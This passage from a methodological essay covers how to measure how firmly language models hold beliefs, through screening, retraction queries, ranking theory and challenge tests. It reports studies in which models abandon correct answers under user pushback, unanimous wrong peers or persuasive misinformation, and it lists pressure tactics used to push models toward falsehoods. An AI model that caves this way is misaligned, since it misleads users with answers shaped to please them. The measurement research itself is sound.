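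One answer is to use a weaker definition of "belief". Wilder argues on his blog that attributing beliefs to a system is useful when its behaviour is coherent enough for those beliefs to predict what it will do next. Under this definition, behavioural measurements remain valid whatever the truth about the model's mind. An experimenter can still establish which statements a model affirms under every wording, and which of them it drops when shown that they conflict. That may be enough for someone who needs to know whether a correction will last.

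Other conclusions depend on the model having beliefs. If it has none, its inconsistencies are not lapses and its false answers cannot be lies, since lying means asserting what one does not believe. If the model is a simulator, results from one system prompt or persona may not hold for another, so the experimenter has to report the set-up along with the numbers. Results can also depend on how far the model has reasoned when it is questioned. Smolin and Wilder let a model begin reasoning about a case, split the run into several branches and questioned each separately, and found that the model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it deliberated.

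### A screening procedure

The statements must be precise enough to be true or false. Hase and colleagues found "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" marked as true in a dataset used for model editing, although people disagree about what the claim means.

1. Write each statement in a plain form, in three paraphrases and as a negation.
2. Put each of these five sentences to the model as a yes-or-no question in a fresh context, keeping the system prompt and settings the same and switching off any memory of earlier conversations.
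3. Calculate the credence for each sentence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and note how much probability goes to other replies.
4. Class the statement as believed if the plain form and all three paraphrases reach 0.8 and the negation is at 0.2 or below. Class it as disbelieved if the plain form and paraphrases are all at 0.2 or below and the negation reaches 0.8. Everything else is undecided.

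Fresh contexts matter because a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them to stay consistent. Asking about the negation helps identify a model that tends to say yes to whatever it is asked. The share of "yes" among repeated answers can replace the token probabilities if they are unavailable, or if the model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning may already have pushed the probability of "yes" close to 0 or 1. Twenty repetitions are too few, because if the true share is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.09 with 20 answers, compared with 0.04 with 100.

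The following credences are invented.

| Statement | Plain form | Paraphrases | Negation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.98 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.96 | 0.03 | Believed |
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon | 0.04 | 0.06, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.93 | Disbelieved |
| Mary Shelley finished *Frankenstein* before she turned twenty | 0.90 | 0.66, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.45 | Undecided |

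The statement about *Frankenstein* is undecided because one paraphrase falls below the threshold and the model gives the negation nearly even odds. An experimenter who asked only the plain question, or who averaged the four positive wordings to get 0.81, would have classed it as a belief. Recording why a statement is undecided helps separate cases where the model has no opinion, with credence near 0.5 under every wording, from cases like this one, where the answer depends on the phrasing.

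The experimenter has to choose the cut-off, here 0.8, because Hofweber and colleagues require only that the probability of assent be "sufficiently high" and no theory supplies the number. The experimenter should therefore state the cut-off and repeat the sorting with others. At 0.6, with 0.4 as the limit for the negation, nothing in the table changes. At 0.95 and 0.05, the Great Wall statement becomes undecided. A few control statements help to show whether the procedure works. It should classify the model as believing some very well-known facts and as undecided on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Herrmann and Levinstein use the star example to illustrate a claim on which no model could have a reasonable belief.

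When a later test will set two believed statements against each other, the experimenter should also screen their conjunction, which may fall below the cut-off even when both statements pass. In the table, the statement about Canberra and the negation of the one about the Great Wall qualify as beliefs, provided the negation also passes in several paraphrases of its own. The statement about *Frankenstein* does not qualify. If the experimenter set it against the statement about Canberra, the model would very likely keep the latter, and the result would look like a comparison between a strong belief and a weak one.

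## Asking the model which of two beliefs it would give up

The screening leaves a list of statements that the model believes. To rank two of them, p and q, the experimenter needs to know which the model would keep if it had to give up p ∧ q. Nobody can delete a conjunction from a model's beliefs on request, but it is easy to tell a model that p and q are not both true and ask what it believes then. This is a revision and the rule for recovering the ordering concerns contraction, but the Harper identity connects the two. Applied to p ∧ q, it reads:

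K ÷ (p ∧ q) = K ∩ (K ∗ ¬(p ∧ q))

So the agent keeps p after giving up p ∧ q exactly when it already believed p and still believes it after accepting that p and q are not both true. The screening has already established the first condition, and asking about p after the agent is told that p and q are not both true shows whether the second holds. Therefore, for two believed statements that are not logical truths, p ≤ q if and only if p ∉ K ∗ ¬(p ∧ q). A retraction query applies this rule and has four possible outcomes.

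| What the model still affirms | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only p | p is more entrenched than q |
| Only q | q is more entrenched than p |
| Neither | p and q are equally entrenched |
| Both | The model did not take up the supposition, so the run gives no comparison |

In the Cleopatra example, a tie can arise if the reader hears that she did not have both a son and a daughter, stops trusting the book, and drops both beliefs. Under the theory, this is a tie whether he now has no opinion on either statement or thinks both are false.

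Reading "neither" as a tie assumes that the agent gives up no more than it has to. The user studies in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) found that people often give up more, that explanations play a large part in how they resolve an inconsistency, and that strictly minimal revisions can diverge from what they expect. A model that learned from human writing might likewise drop two unequally entrenched beliefs because a single explanation rules out both. One check is to compare each of the tied statements, p and q, with a third statement, r. If p and q are equally entrenched, both comparisons should give the same result.

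When the model affirms both statements, it has either rejected the news or failed to apply it. Asking whether p and q are both true helps to tell which. The experimenter has to leave these runs out of the comparison but should report how many there were, because a model will probably reject the news most often when it is very sure of both statements. The top of the ordering may therefore have the fewest usable runs.

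A literature search found no study that had built an entrenchment ordering for a language model from its revised answers, so the procedure described here comes from the theory and has not been tested. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) is the nearest work. It uses "retraction" to mean that a model admits an answer it has just given was wrong. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53 per cent of its wrong answers, and 91 per cent of the answers it retracted were wrong. The 8B version was about as precise but retracted only 26 per cent of its wrong answers. Probes for the model's belief predicted these retractions better than the correctness of the answers did, which is mild evidence that what a model gives up depends on what it believes. But the experiment tested one answer at a time and never made the model choose between two beliefs.

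A retraction query also has no agreed correct answer. Hase and colleagues note that many proposals specify which beliefs an agent should give up, but none has been generally accepted. The experimenter can check whether the model's choices are consistent with each other, but not whether it gave up the right belief.

### Wording the query

One possible wording is: "At least one of the two statements below is false, and has been false all along. Possibly both are. For each statement, answer 'true', 'false' or 'impossible to tell'."

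The phrase "possibly both" is there because a model could take "not both true" to mean that exactly one is true. That reading would rule out both being false, which is the most likely case when the two beliefs come from the same unreliable source.

The phrase "all along" makes the query ask for revision rather than update. Rens (2016), in *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination*, distinguishes revision, in which an agent learns something about a world that has stayed the same, from update, in which it learns that the world has changed. He repeats an example in which someone believes that a beaker contains acid, dips in a piece of litmus paper and sees it turn blue. Under the standard theory of update, she would have to conclude that something extraordinary had happened, such as somebody switching the contents. The sensible conclusion is that the beaker never held acid.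 A language model is especially likely to treat revision as update because its training data stop at a certain date. Told that "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and some other statement are not both true, it might infer that Australia has moved its capital since that date. Its answer would then reflect how easily each fact could change, and a firmly held belief about a changeable fact would look weak. Using statements about the past, or about things that do not change, reduces this risk.

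The experimenter can present the information that at least one of the two beliefs is false as a supposition or as evidence. A model is less likely to contest a supposition, but the wording should be "suppose that at least one of these is false" and never "suppose that one of these had been false". The first wording presents the falsehood as a discovery about the actual world, which is what revision requires, while the second asks the model to imagine a different world. This difference can change which conclusions are right. For example, "if Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, somebody else did" is plainly right, but "if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, somebody else would have" is plainly wrong.

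Evidence avoids that ambiguity, but the model has to find it credible. If the two beliefs are well-known, unrelated facts, the model may reasonably doubt it, because hardly anything could show that at least one is false without showing which. A short story can supply such evidence by describing a fact-checker who went through a list containing both statements, found that at least one of them was wrong, and did not record which. The story must not favour either statement. Using both formats on the same pairs would show how much the results depend on the format.

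The third answer option is necessary because an agent with two equally entrenched beliefs may end up with no opinion on either. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) also lets models answer that a statement is true, false, or neither, and groups the last two as "not true". The same grouping works here, since a model has given up a belief whether it now denies it or suspends judgement. But "impossible to tell" is a better label for the third option than "neither true nor false", which describes a defect in the statement rather than a tie between the agent's beliefs.

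A shorter method is to ask the model which of two beliefs it holds more firmly. The theory allows this. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* points out that the definition of entrenchment refers to no contraction or revision function, and Booth explains the relation in terms of how easy the agent would find it to give up each sentence. But the answer would be the model's prediction about itself, and Freedman and Toni's results give reason to distrust such predictions. With the retraction query, the experimenter asks about the statements instead and infers the ordering from the answers.

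An experimenter can also keep the news and force a choice by asking, "Which of the two is true?" This needs only one answer, and the experimenter can read its probability from the first token. But the model must pick one statement even when it would have dropped both or accepted neither half of the news. If it holds the two equally firmly, its choice is arbitrary and may favor whichever statement came first.

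### Contexts, repetitions and the choice of pairs

Each run needs a fresh context, as each screening question did, but both questions within a run should share that context. Suppose a model keeps only p in half its runs and only q in the other half. If it answers both questions in one context, it will never affirm both statements. If the experimenter instead asks about p and q in separate contexts and pairs the answers afterwards, each of the four outcomes will appear about a quarter of the time, and half the data will look like ties or refusals that never happened. The drawback of a shared context is that the first answer influences the second, since a model that has just called p true can work out that q is false. The experimenter should therefore vary which statement comes first in the news and which comes first in the questions. That gives four arrangements, and 20 runs allow five of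 each.

Twenty runs are enough to tell a near-certain outcome from an even split, but telling a 60 per cent preference from an even split takes about 200. Repeating the question doesn't help if the experimenter has switched off random sampling, because the model will give nearly the same output every time. It is then better to read the answer probabilities directly or to vary the wording from run to run.

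Four statements make 6 pairs, but 50 make 1,225, which requires 24,500 runs at 20 runs per pair. Merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, can order 50 statements with at most 237 comparisons. It skips the other pairs by assuming that the model's choices are transitive. If the model keeps p over q and q over r, the sort never compares p with r, so it returns a ranking even if the model's choices form a cycle. Comparing all pairs is feasible up to about 15 statements (105 pairs). With longer lists, the experimenter can sort first and then test a random sample of the skipped pairs.

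### An invented example with four statements

Suppose the screening has classed four statements as believed: copper conducts electricity, the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815, the Danube flows into the Black Sea, and Schubert wrote more than six hundred songs. The experimenter runs the query 20 times on each of the six pairs. The counts below are made up.

| Pair | Only first kept | Only second kept | Neither kept | Both kept |
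|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, Waterloo | 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Copper, Danube | 15 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Copper, Schubert | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Waterloo, Danube | 3 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Waterloo, Schubert | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Danube, Schubert | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The experimenter needs to fix a rule in advance for turning counts into comparisons. Here, an outcome decides a pair if it occurs in at least 15 of the 20 runs, and otherwise the pair is unresolved. An outcome with a 50 per cent chance on each run would reach 15 in about 2 per cent of sets of 20 runs.

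Under this rule copper outlasts the other three, Waterloo and the Danube tie, and each of them outlasts Schubert. The ordering is:

Schubert < Danube ≡ Waterloo < copper

where ≡ means equally entrenched. All six results agree with it. The tie also passes the check with a third statement, since Waterloo and the Danube both lose to copper and both beat Schubert by similar margins.

The pair counts as a tie because the model dropped both statements in 15 runs. If it had kept only Waterloo in ten runs and only the Danube in the other ten, the pair would count as unresolved rather than tied, because the two beliefs may be incomparable.

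Treating every unresolved pair as a tie can also produce ties that are not transitive. Suppose the model had kept the Danube and given up Schubert in 13 runs instead of 15. Waterloo would then tie with the Danube, and the Danube with Schubert, but Waterloo would still outrank Schubert. No entrenchment ordering allows this, because its ties must be transitive. An ordering that ignores small differences, so that ties may not carry over along a chain, is called a semiorder. In *Threshold-based belief change*, Raidl and Rott arrive at semiorders on purely theoretical grounds, by requiring a belief to clear a threshold of firmness. A broken chain of ties may therefore result from the cut-off, and more runs on the doubtful pair will often settle the matter.

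### What a Bradley–Terry fit adds

An experimenter who wants scores instead of an ordering can fit a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise contests into a rating of the contestants. It gives each statement i a score s(i) and assumes that:

probability that i outlasts j = 1 / (1 + exp(s(j) − s(i)))

Equal scores give each statement an even chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring statement a 73 per cent chance. A simple way to handle the other outcomes is to count a "neither" as half a win for each statement and to leave out every "both". With Schubert fixed at 0, the scores that best fit the invented counts are 1.6 for the Danube, 1.8 for Waterloo and 3.6 for copper.

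The fit pools evidence across pairs. The score for copper depends on all three comparisons that include it and on the comparisons among the other beliefs, so the experimenter can estimate how two beliefs compare even when that pair has few usable runs or none. The fit also gives standard errors. The difference between the scores for Waterloo and the Danube is 0.14, with a standard error of roughly 0.4, so the data don't show which of the two beliefs the model holds more firmly.

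The fit assumes that a single scale explains every contest, so copper's lead over Schubert has to equal its lead over Waterloo plus Waterloo's lead over Schubert. If the model kept copper over Waterloo, Waterloo over Schubert, and Schubert over copper, the fit would still return scores, probably close together, and anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the beliefs were about equally firm. Counting each tie as half a win also makes 15 ties look the same as an even split. For both reasons, the raw table has to accompany the scores.

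A more serious difficulty is that the distances between scores depend partly on the experimenter's settings. In the theory, an agent always keeps the more entrenched of two beliefs, however small the difference, so every contest should end 20 to 0 and the scores should be infinitely far apart. The distances are finite because the model's choices are partly random, and the experimenter controls some of that randomness. If the model answers a forced choice with a single token, halving the sampling temperature (the setting that governs how random the output is) doubles the log-odds of its choice. The gaps between scores double too, although the model's beliefs haven't changed. Bradley–Terry scores measure how reliably a choice repeats under given settings, so copper's 3.6 doesn't mean twice the entrenchment of Waterloo's 1.8.

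### Why pairwise answers may only reflect confidence

Even a perfectly consistent set of choices leaves open whether the method has measured entrenchment. If p and q are not both true, then either p holds without q, or q holds without p, or both are false. The probabilities of the first two cases are:

P(p ∧ ¬q) = P(p) − P(p ∧ q)

P(q ∧ ¬p) = P(q) − P(p ∧ q)

The probability of "p without q" is P(p) − P(p ∧ q), and that of "q without p" is P(q) − P(p ∧ q). They differ by P(p) − P(q), so "p without q" is more probable exactly when p is more probable than q. Learning that p and q are not both true divides the probabilities of "p without q" and "q without p" by 1 − P(p ∧ q), which leaves their order unchanged.

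A model with probabilities but no entrenchment ordering could always keep whichever statement is more likely after the new information. Its choices would then be transitive and follow its ranking by confidence, so they would look just like those of an agent whose entrenchment ordering happens to match its confidence.

Random sampling does not help. Abe's probabilities were 0.95 for the party's support, 0.91 for Ms Smith's vote and 0.87 for both. Given that the two statements are not both true, there is a 62 per cent chance (0.08 out of 0.13) that only the first is true, a 31 per cent chance that only the second is true, and an 8 per cent chance that both are false. In 20 runs, a model that sampled its answers with these probabilities would keep only the first statement about 12 times, only the second about 6 times and neither about twice. An experimenter could easily mistake this for a moderately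 clear preference with some noise and a few ties.

How much this matters depends partly on what entrenchment means. *Modal Logics for Qualitative Possibility and Beliefs* (2013) says entrenchment orderings are meant to represent how certain an agent is of its beliefs. On that account, we would expect the model's choices to match its confidence, at least among simple statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more entrenched belief as one that is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, and it need not be more certain. Asking the model to choose between two beliefs can't show which account is right when both predict that it will keep the same one.

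Asking a model which of two beliefs it would give up can distinguish entrenchment from confidence when the two predict different choices. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.99 in an isolated fact and 0.95 in a general principle on which many of its other beliefs depend. If it reliably keeps the principle and gives up the fact, its confidence does not explain the choice. Experimenters should therefore look for such pairs, measure credence in both statements with the same wording and settings, and report where the model gives up the belief it is more confident in.

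Such a departure has to be larger than the error in the credences. One can predict how probable p should be after the news from the credences in p, q and their conjunction, but the prediction depends on small differences between numbers close to 1. In Abe's case, the predicted probability is 62 per cent. If his confidence in the party's support were 93 per cent instead of 95, with the other two figures unchanged, it would be 46 per cent.

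Adding compound statements to the list recovers more of the ordering but does not remove the problem. Since p entails p ∨ q, telling the model that p and p ∨ q are not both true is the same as telling it that p is false, and it then keeps p ∨ q only if it keeps q. This comparison distinguishes Abe from Bob, but their conditional probabilities for Ms Smith's vote also distinguish them.

### Ranking theory: from an order to numbers

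An ordering does not record how much more entrenched one belief is than another, and the distances in a Bradley–Terry fit depend on sampling noise. Ranking theory, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed in the 1980s, gives these distances a meaning that does not depend on sampling noise. Spohn's *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (2007) sets out the theory and a way to measure its numerical ranks.

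A ranking function κ (kappa) assigns each statement A a number from 0 to infinity for how strongly the agent disbelieves it. A rank of 0 means the agent does not disbelieve A. This is weaker than believing A, since someone with no opinion gives rank 0 to both A and ¬A. The agent believes A when it disbelieves ¬A, meaning κ(¬A) > 0, and a higher κ(¬A) means a firmer belief. The firmness numbers in the four-world example were ranks of this kind.

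A logical truth has rank 0 and a contradiction has rank infinity. Disjunctions obey the law:

κ(A ∨ B) = min(κ(A), κ(B))

A disjunction is as disbelieved as its less disbelieved part. This restates conjunctiveness in terms of disbelief, because the firmness of p ∧ q is the disbelief in ¬p ∨ ¬q, which equals the lower of the firmnesses of p and q. The law of negation, that at least one of κ(A) and κ(¬A) is 0, follows because A ∨ ¬A is a logical truth and so has rank 0. Nobody who obeys the laws therefore disbelieves both a statement and its negation.

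What the numbers add to an ordering is the conditional rank, the disbelief in B on the assumption that A is true:

κ(B given A) = κ(A ∧ B) − κ(A)

Subtracting ranks only makes sense if the distances between them mean something. Abe gives rank 2 to the world where only q is true and rank 3 to the world where neither p nor q is true. His disbelief in ¬q given ¬p is therefore 3 − 2 = 1, so on the assumption that the party will not support the proposal, he believes with firmness 1 that Ms Smith will still vote for it. Bob's two ranks are reversed, so on the same assumption he disbelieves with firmness 1 that she will vote for it.

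Conditional ranks also define when one belief supports another. A supports B if the agent would believe B more firmly, or disbelieve it less firmly, given A than given ¬A. Spohn points out that this relation is symmetric (if A supports B, then B supports A) but not transitive.

The theory's main advantage over AGM is that it handles repeated change. An AGM contraction takes a belief set with an ordering and returns a belief set without one, so nothing determines what the agent would give up next. Contracting a ranking function produces a new ranking function, so the agent can give up further beliefs by the same rule any number of times. To give up p, the agent lowers the rank of every world in which p is false by the same amount, until the most plausible of them has rank 0, and leaves the ranks of all other worlds unchanged.

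Spohn assigns ranks to propositions, which are sets of possibilities, rather than to sentences, so two sentences that are true in the same possibilities get the same rank. A language model receives sentences and may treat two paraphrases differently. An experimenter who uses the theory therefore has to show that the model ranks paraphrases equally, which Spohn assumes.

### Measuring ranks by repeated contraction

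The numerical values of ranks may look arbitrary, because what an agent still believes after giving up one belief depends only on the order of the ranks. Spohn compares ranks to numerical utility, which gained acceptance only after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive it from preferences. He similarly derives ranks from what the agent still believes after giving up several beliefs in succession.

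The table below shows three agents in the four-world example. They order the worlds in the same way but at different distances, and each gives up p and then q. The ranks are for the worlds where both p and q are true, only p is true, only q is true, and neither is true.

| Starting ranks | After giving up p | After then giving up q | What the agent still believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Only logical truths |
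| 0, 1, 2, 6 | 0, 1, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | p ∨ q |
| 0, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | p → q, and what follows from it |

Any single contraction, including a single retraction query, would give the same result for all three agents, but after two contractions their results differ. The second agent keeps p ∨ q because the gap in rank between its last two worlds, 4, is larger than the gap between its first two, 1. The third agent keeps "if p, then q" because its first gap, 3, is larger than its last, 1. The first agent's two gaps are equal. The surviving belief therefore shows which gap is larger. It also shows whether p is a reason for q, as in the third agent, a reason against it, as in the second, or irrelevant to it, as in the first.

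Spohn's full procedure first orders the ranks using single contractions of conjunctions, by the same rule that underlies the retraction query. It then uses sequences of contractions to compare rank differences among mutually exclusive propositions. Next, it extends these comparisons to any four propositions by assuming that, for every proposition with a finite rank, there are several mutually exclusive propositions of the same rank. Finally, it converts the comparisons into numbers using the general theory of difference measurement.

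*The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Hild and Spohn, 2008) shows that an agent's behaviour under repeated contraction fixes its ranking function up to multiplication by a positive constant. We can therefore say that an agent holds one belief twice as firmly as another. Each agent's unit is arbitrary, however, so we can't say that one model holds a belief twice as firmly as another model does.

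They also list the laws that repeated contractions must satisfy for such a function to exist. The order of two contractions can matter. For instance, the third agent in the table ends up believing "if p, then q" when it gives up p first, but "if q, then p" when it gives up q first. The order must not matter, though, when the two things the agent stops disbelieving are logically incompatible.

It is doubtful that this could be done with a language model. The retraction query avoids contraction by using a revision instead, but this doesn't work for a sequence. In ranking theory, the outcome of a second revision depends on how firmly the agent accepted the first piece of news, which the experimenter does not know. Spohn uses contraction because it has no such unknown quantity, but it requires an instruction such as "set aside your opinion on whether p", and a model might respond by merely avoiding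 the subject. The richness assumption is also hard to satisfy with a short list of sentences, and noise in one answer would affect everything inferred from it. Spohn concedes that people have no reliable intuitions about differences in firmness among four arbitrary propositions, so he infers those differences from contractions.

A quicker way to get the ranks is to ask for them. *What I Disbelieve* (Go and Anderson, 2026) reports six experiments that did this with people. In the first two, 168 students online and 63 in a laboratory rated statements from 0 (not surprising) to infinity (impossible). One question was how surprised they would be to meet someone from Quebec who spoke only a given language. Across the experiments, participants almost never disbelieved both a statement and its negation, except in a task about a lottery, so their ratings largely fit the law of negation.

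The law of disjunction, which gives a disjunction the lower of its parts' two ranks, did not hold. Online, the median disbelief was 5 for a person speaking only Spanish, 10 for only Urdu, and 8 for only Spanish or only Urdu. If everyone had obeyed the law, the last figure could not have exceeded 5. Only about 39 per cent of the responses gave the disjunction the lower rank, and 35 per cent gave it the higher. Go and Anderson conclude that people average the parts.

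Averaging also violates dominance, which is not specific to ranking theory. Someone who disbelieves "Spanish" at 5 and "Spanish or Urdu" at 8 holds "not Spanish" less firmly than "neither Spanish nor Urdu", which entails it. A language model that has learned from people's judgements may average in the same way, so an experimenter who asks one for ranks should include some disjunctions along with their parts.

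## Challenging the model's answers and recording which it keeps

Researchers have rarely made a language model choose between two of its beliefs, but they have often challenged a single answer and recorded whether the model kept it. This challenge test has four steps.

1. Ask a question in a fresh context and record the answer, along with the probability of each option if token probabilities are available.
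2. Dispute the answer. The challenge may be a bare "Are you sure?", a different answer from another source, an argument, or an appeal to the model's relationship with the user.
3. Ask the question again in the same format, and record the new answer and its probability.
4. Repeat the challenge for a fixed number of turns, or until the model changes its answer.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses a short version with two rebuttals. The user asks whether a statement is accurate, then objects that reliable sources contradict the answer, and finally claims to have checked the references and tells the model to correct itself. The model passes if it asserts the statement at both the start and the end.

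Sutradhar and Roger divide the number of passes by the number of all conversations, including those in which the model never asserted the statement. Suppose a model asserts the statement in 60 of 100 conversations and still asserts it at the end of 45 of those. Its score is 45 per cent, but it kept the belief in 75 per cent of the conversations where it had expressed it. The 45 per cent score shows whether an implanted fact will survive in use, while measuring firmness requires the 75 per cent figure. As with screening before ranking, the model must hold a belief before we can measure how firmly it holds it.

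### Four scores

The simplest score is the share of answers the model changes after a challenge. It needs a baseline, because a model may answer differently the second time even if nobody objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured this baseline by asking again while hiding the model's first answer and giving it no advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o then changed 35 per cent of its answers to hard two-option questions.

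In longer tests, researchers also count the turns until the model changes its answer. Conversations in which it never changes its answer have no such count, and leaving them out makes a firm model look weak. If a model changes its answer at the first turn in 2 conversations out of 100 and never in the other 98, the average over those 2 is one turn. A safer measure is the share of conversations in which the model still keeps its original answer after each turn.

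The change in log odds records a loss of confidence even when the answer stays the same. The log odds of a probability P are ln(P / (1 − P)). A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers them by 1.65, while an equal fall from 0.60 to 0.56 lowers them by only 0.16. The scale suits firm beliefs because most of them have probabilities near 1, and it spreads out that range. It also magnifies any measurement error there.

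Finally, researchers can check whether the changes were improvements. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, define the harmful revision rate as the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the beneficial revision rate as the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. A model that never changes its answers scores zero on both. Neither rate measures firmness directly, since a false belief can be as firm as a true one, but together they help distinguish a model that changes its answers for good reasons from one that changes them whenever it is challenged.

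### When the model can see its first answer

Kumaran and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt introduced an invented adviser, described as another language model with an accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent. The adviser agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer. The researchers either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". Unlike a person, a language model has no memory outside its context, so replacing the answer removes every trace of the choice.

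Opposing advice changed 85 per cent of Gemma's answers when its first answer was hidden and 39 per cent when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the adviser agreed or gave no answer, Gemma never changed it. Seeing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

The table gives the results for opposing advice in four models. For trials where the first answer was hidden, the last column compares the average loss of confidence with the loss that Bayes' theorem prescribes.

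| Model | Changed, first answer hidden | Changed, first answer shown | Loss of confidence relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% | 2.6 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% | 3.4 times |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | 2.4 times |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% | Probabilities unavailable |

Two further experiments with Gemma help to explain the effect of showing it its first answer. To test whether the model was just copying, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and then displayed the wrong number as its first answer. It changed that answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when they displayed its real one, so its response still depended on the question. They then repeated the latitude test but attributed the visible answer to a different language model. Gemma changed the answer about as often when it was visible (33 per cent) as when it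 was hidden (31 per cent). Showing the answer therefore made Gemma less likely to change it only when the answer was presented as its own.

This affects any challenge test run in an ordinary conversation, where the model can always see its first answer. Part of the resistance the test records comes from the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already said, which can make the same belief look more than twice as firm.

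The ideal figures come from a short calculation. Let c be the model's confidence in its first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, the probability that the first answer is right becomes:

(1 − a)c / ((1 − a)c + a(1 − c))

With c at 0.9 and a at 0.7, this is 0.79, so an ideal reasoner would keep its answer with less confidence. The result drops below one half exactly when c is less than a, so an ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the reasoner's confidence in its answer. Gemma 3 12B switched much more readily. With its first answer hidden and an adviser who was right 50 per cent of the time, it switched more often than not whenever its confidence was below about 0.77, although such an adviser is only guessing on a two-option question. This threshold rose to 0.92 for advisers who were right 60 per cent of the time and 0.96 for those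 who were right 70 per cent of the time.

The calculation treats the adviser's mistakes as independent of the model's. That is doubtful, because Kumaran and colleagues told the model that its adviser had trained on the same dataset, but shared mistakes can hardly explain why guesses changed so many answers. General agreeableness does not explain the results well either, since advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence by only about 1.1 times the ideal amount. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the results to two separate tendencies, one to stand by a visible answer and another to overreact to contradiction.

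GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024 and Gemma 3 from early 2025. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, did not follow the advice at all. The later studies described below include newer models, but none repeats the comparison between visible and hidden answers.

### Persuasion and peer pressure

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, tested six models on factual knowledge, medical questions and social bias. They checked each belief before the conversation, presented misinformation using various persuasive strategies, and checked the belief for the last time at the fifth turn. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, made 82.5 per cent of its changes at the first persuasive turn, and its conversations ended after 1.1 to 1.4 turns on average. Counting turns cannot separate strong beliefs from weak ones in a model this compliant, because nearly all of them change immediately.

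Models gave way sooner when Huang and colleagues also asked them to state their confidence, which the researchers had expected to make them more careful. Asking for a percentage after every turn may therefore speed up the change the test is meant to measure. Reading token probabilities avoids this. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and the Llama models, are small and from an older generation, so the figures may not apply to current flagship models.

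Qu and colleagues had a model answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions. The model then saw the answers of six simulated peers, without any reasons, and answered again with its first answer still visible. In the "mixed" condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six agreed on either the correct answer or a wrong one.

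| Model | Harmful revision: mixed peers | Harmful revision: all wrong | Beneficial revision: mixed peers | Beneficial revision: all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 96% | 56% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 61% | 24% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 80% | 44% | 59% |
| All four | 16% | 63% | 33% | 52% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, because unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47 points while unanimous correct peers raised beneficial revision by only 19. They acknowledge that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which limits how much its peers can help. The baseline also inflates the contrast. It is a mixed condition in which the correct answer already has the most votes, so switching to six wrong peers is a much larger change than switching to six correct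 ones. With unanimous peers, the rate of harmful revision was 63 per cent and the rate of beneficial revision was 52, a smaller gap.

The models also differ in ways the averages don't show. Qwen went along with a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma hardly ever did. Gemma kept its wrong answers just as consistently as its correct ones, so its low harmful revision rate may not mean that it holds correct beliefs especially firmly.

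Labelling one peer as an authority, such as a team leader, had a smaller effect, raising harmful revision from 16 to 21 per cent when the peers were mixed. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models still changed a quarter of their answers, and Mistral and Llama changed 44 per cent. Qu and colleagues had switched off random sampling, so random word choice does not explain these changes. After changing an answer, the models reported slightly less confidence if the peers had been unanimous than if they had been mixed, which suggests that agreement among the peers changed answers without producing much conviction. All four models date from 2024 and have between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

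### Whether any belief survives sustained pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for beliefs that no amount of conversational pressure would dislodge. They chose five statements that a model should regard as settled: the Earth is not flat, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. Each conversation started from the corresponding falsehood and drew on up to 20 different challenges of four kinds:

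- Epistemic challenges tell the model that it only repeats its training data and cannot check whether those data are right.
- Relational challenges ask it to prove its trust in the user by agreeing.
- Concession exploitation turns its earlier admissions against it.
- Meta-argumentative challenges criticise the way it argues, for instance by describing its replies as a predictable pattern of evasion.

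Sokol and colleagues count a model as giving way if it endorses the falsehood or openly suspends judgement. They do not count cases where the model admits uncertainty but still affirms the truth, or where it frames its reply as hypothetical.

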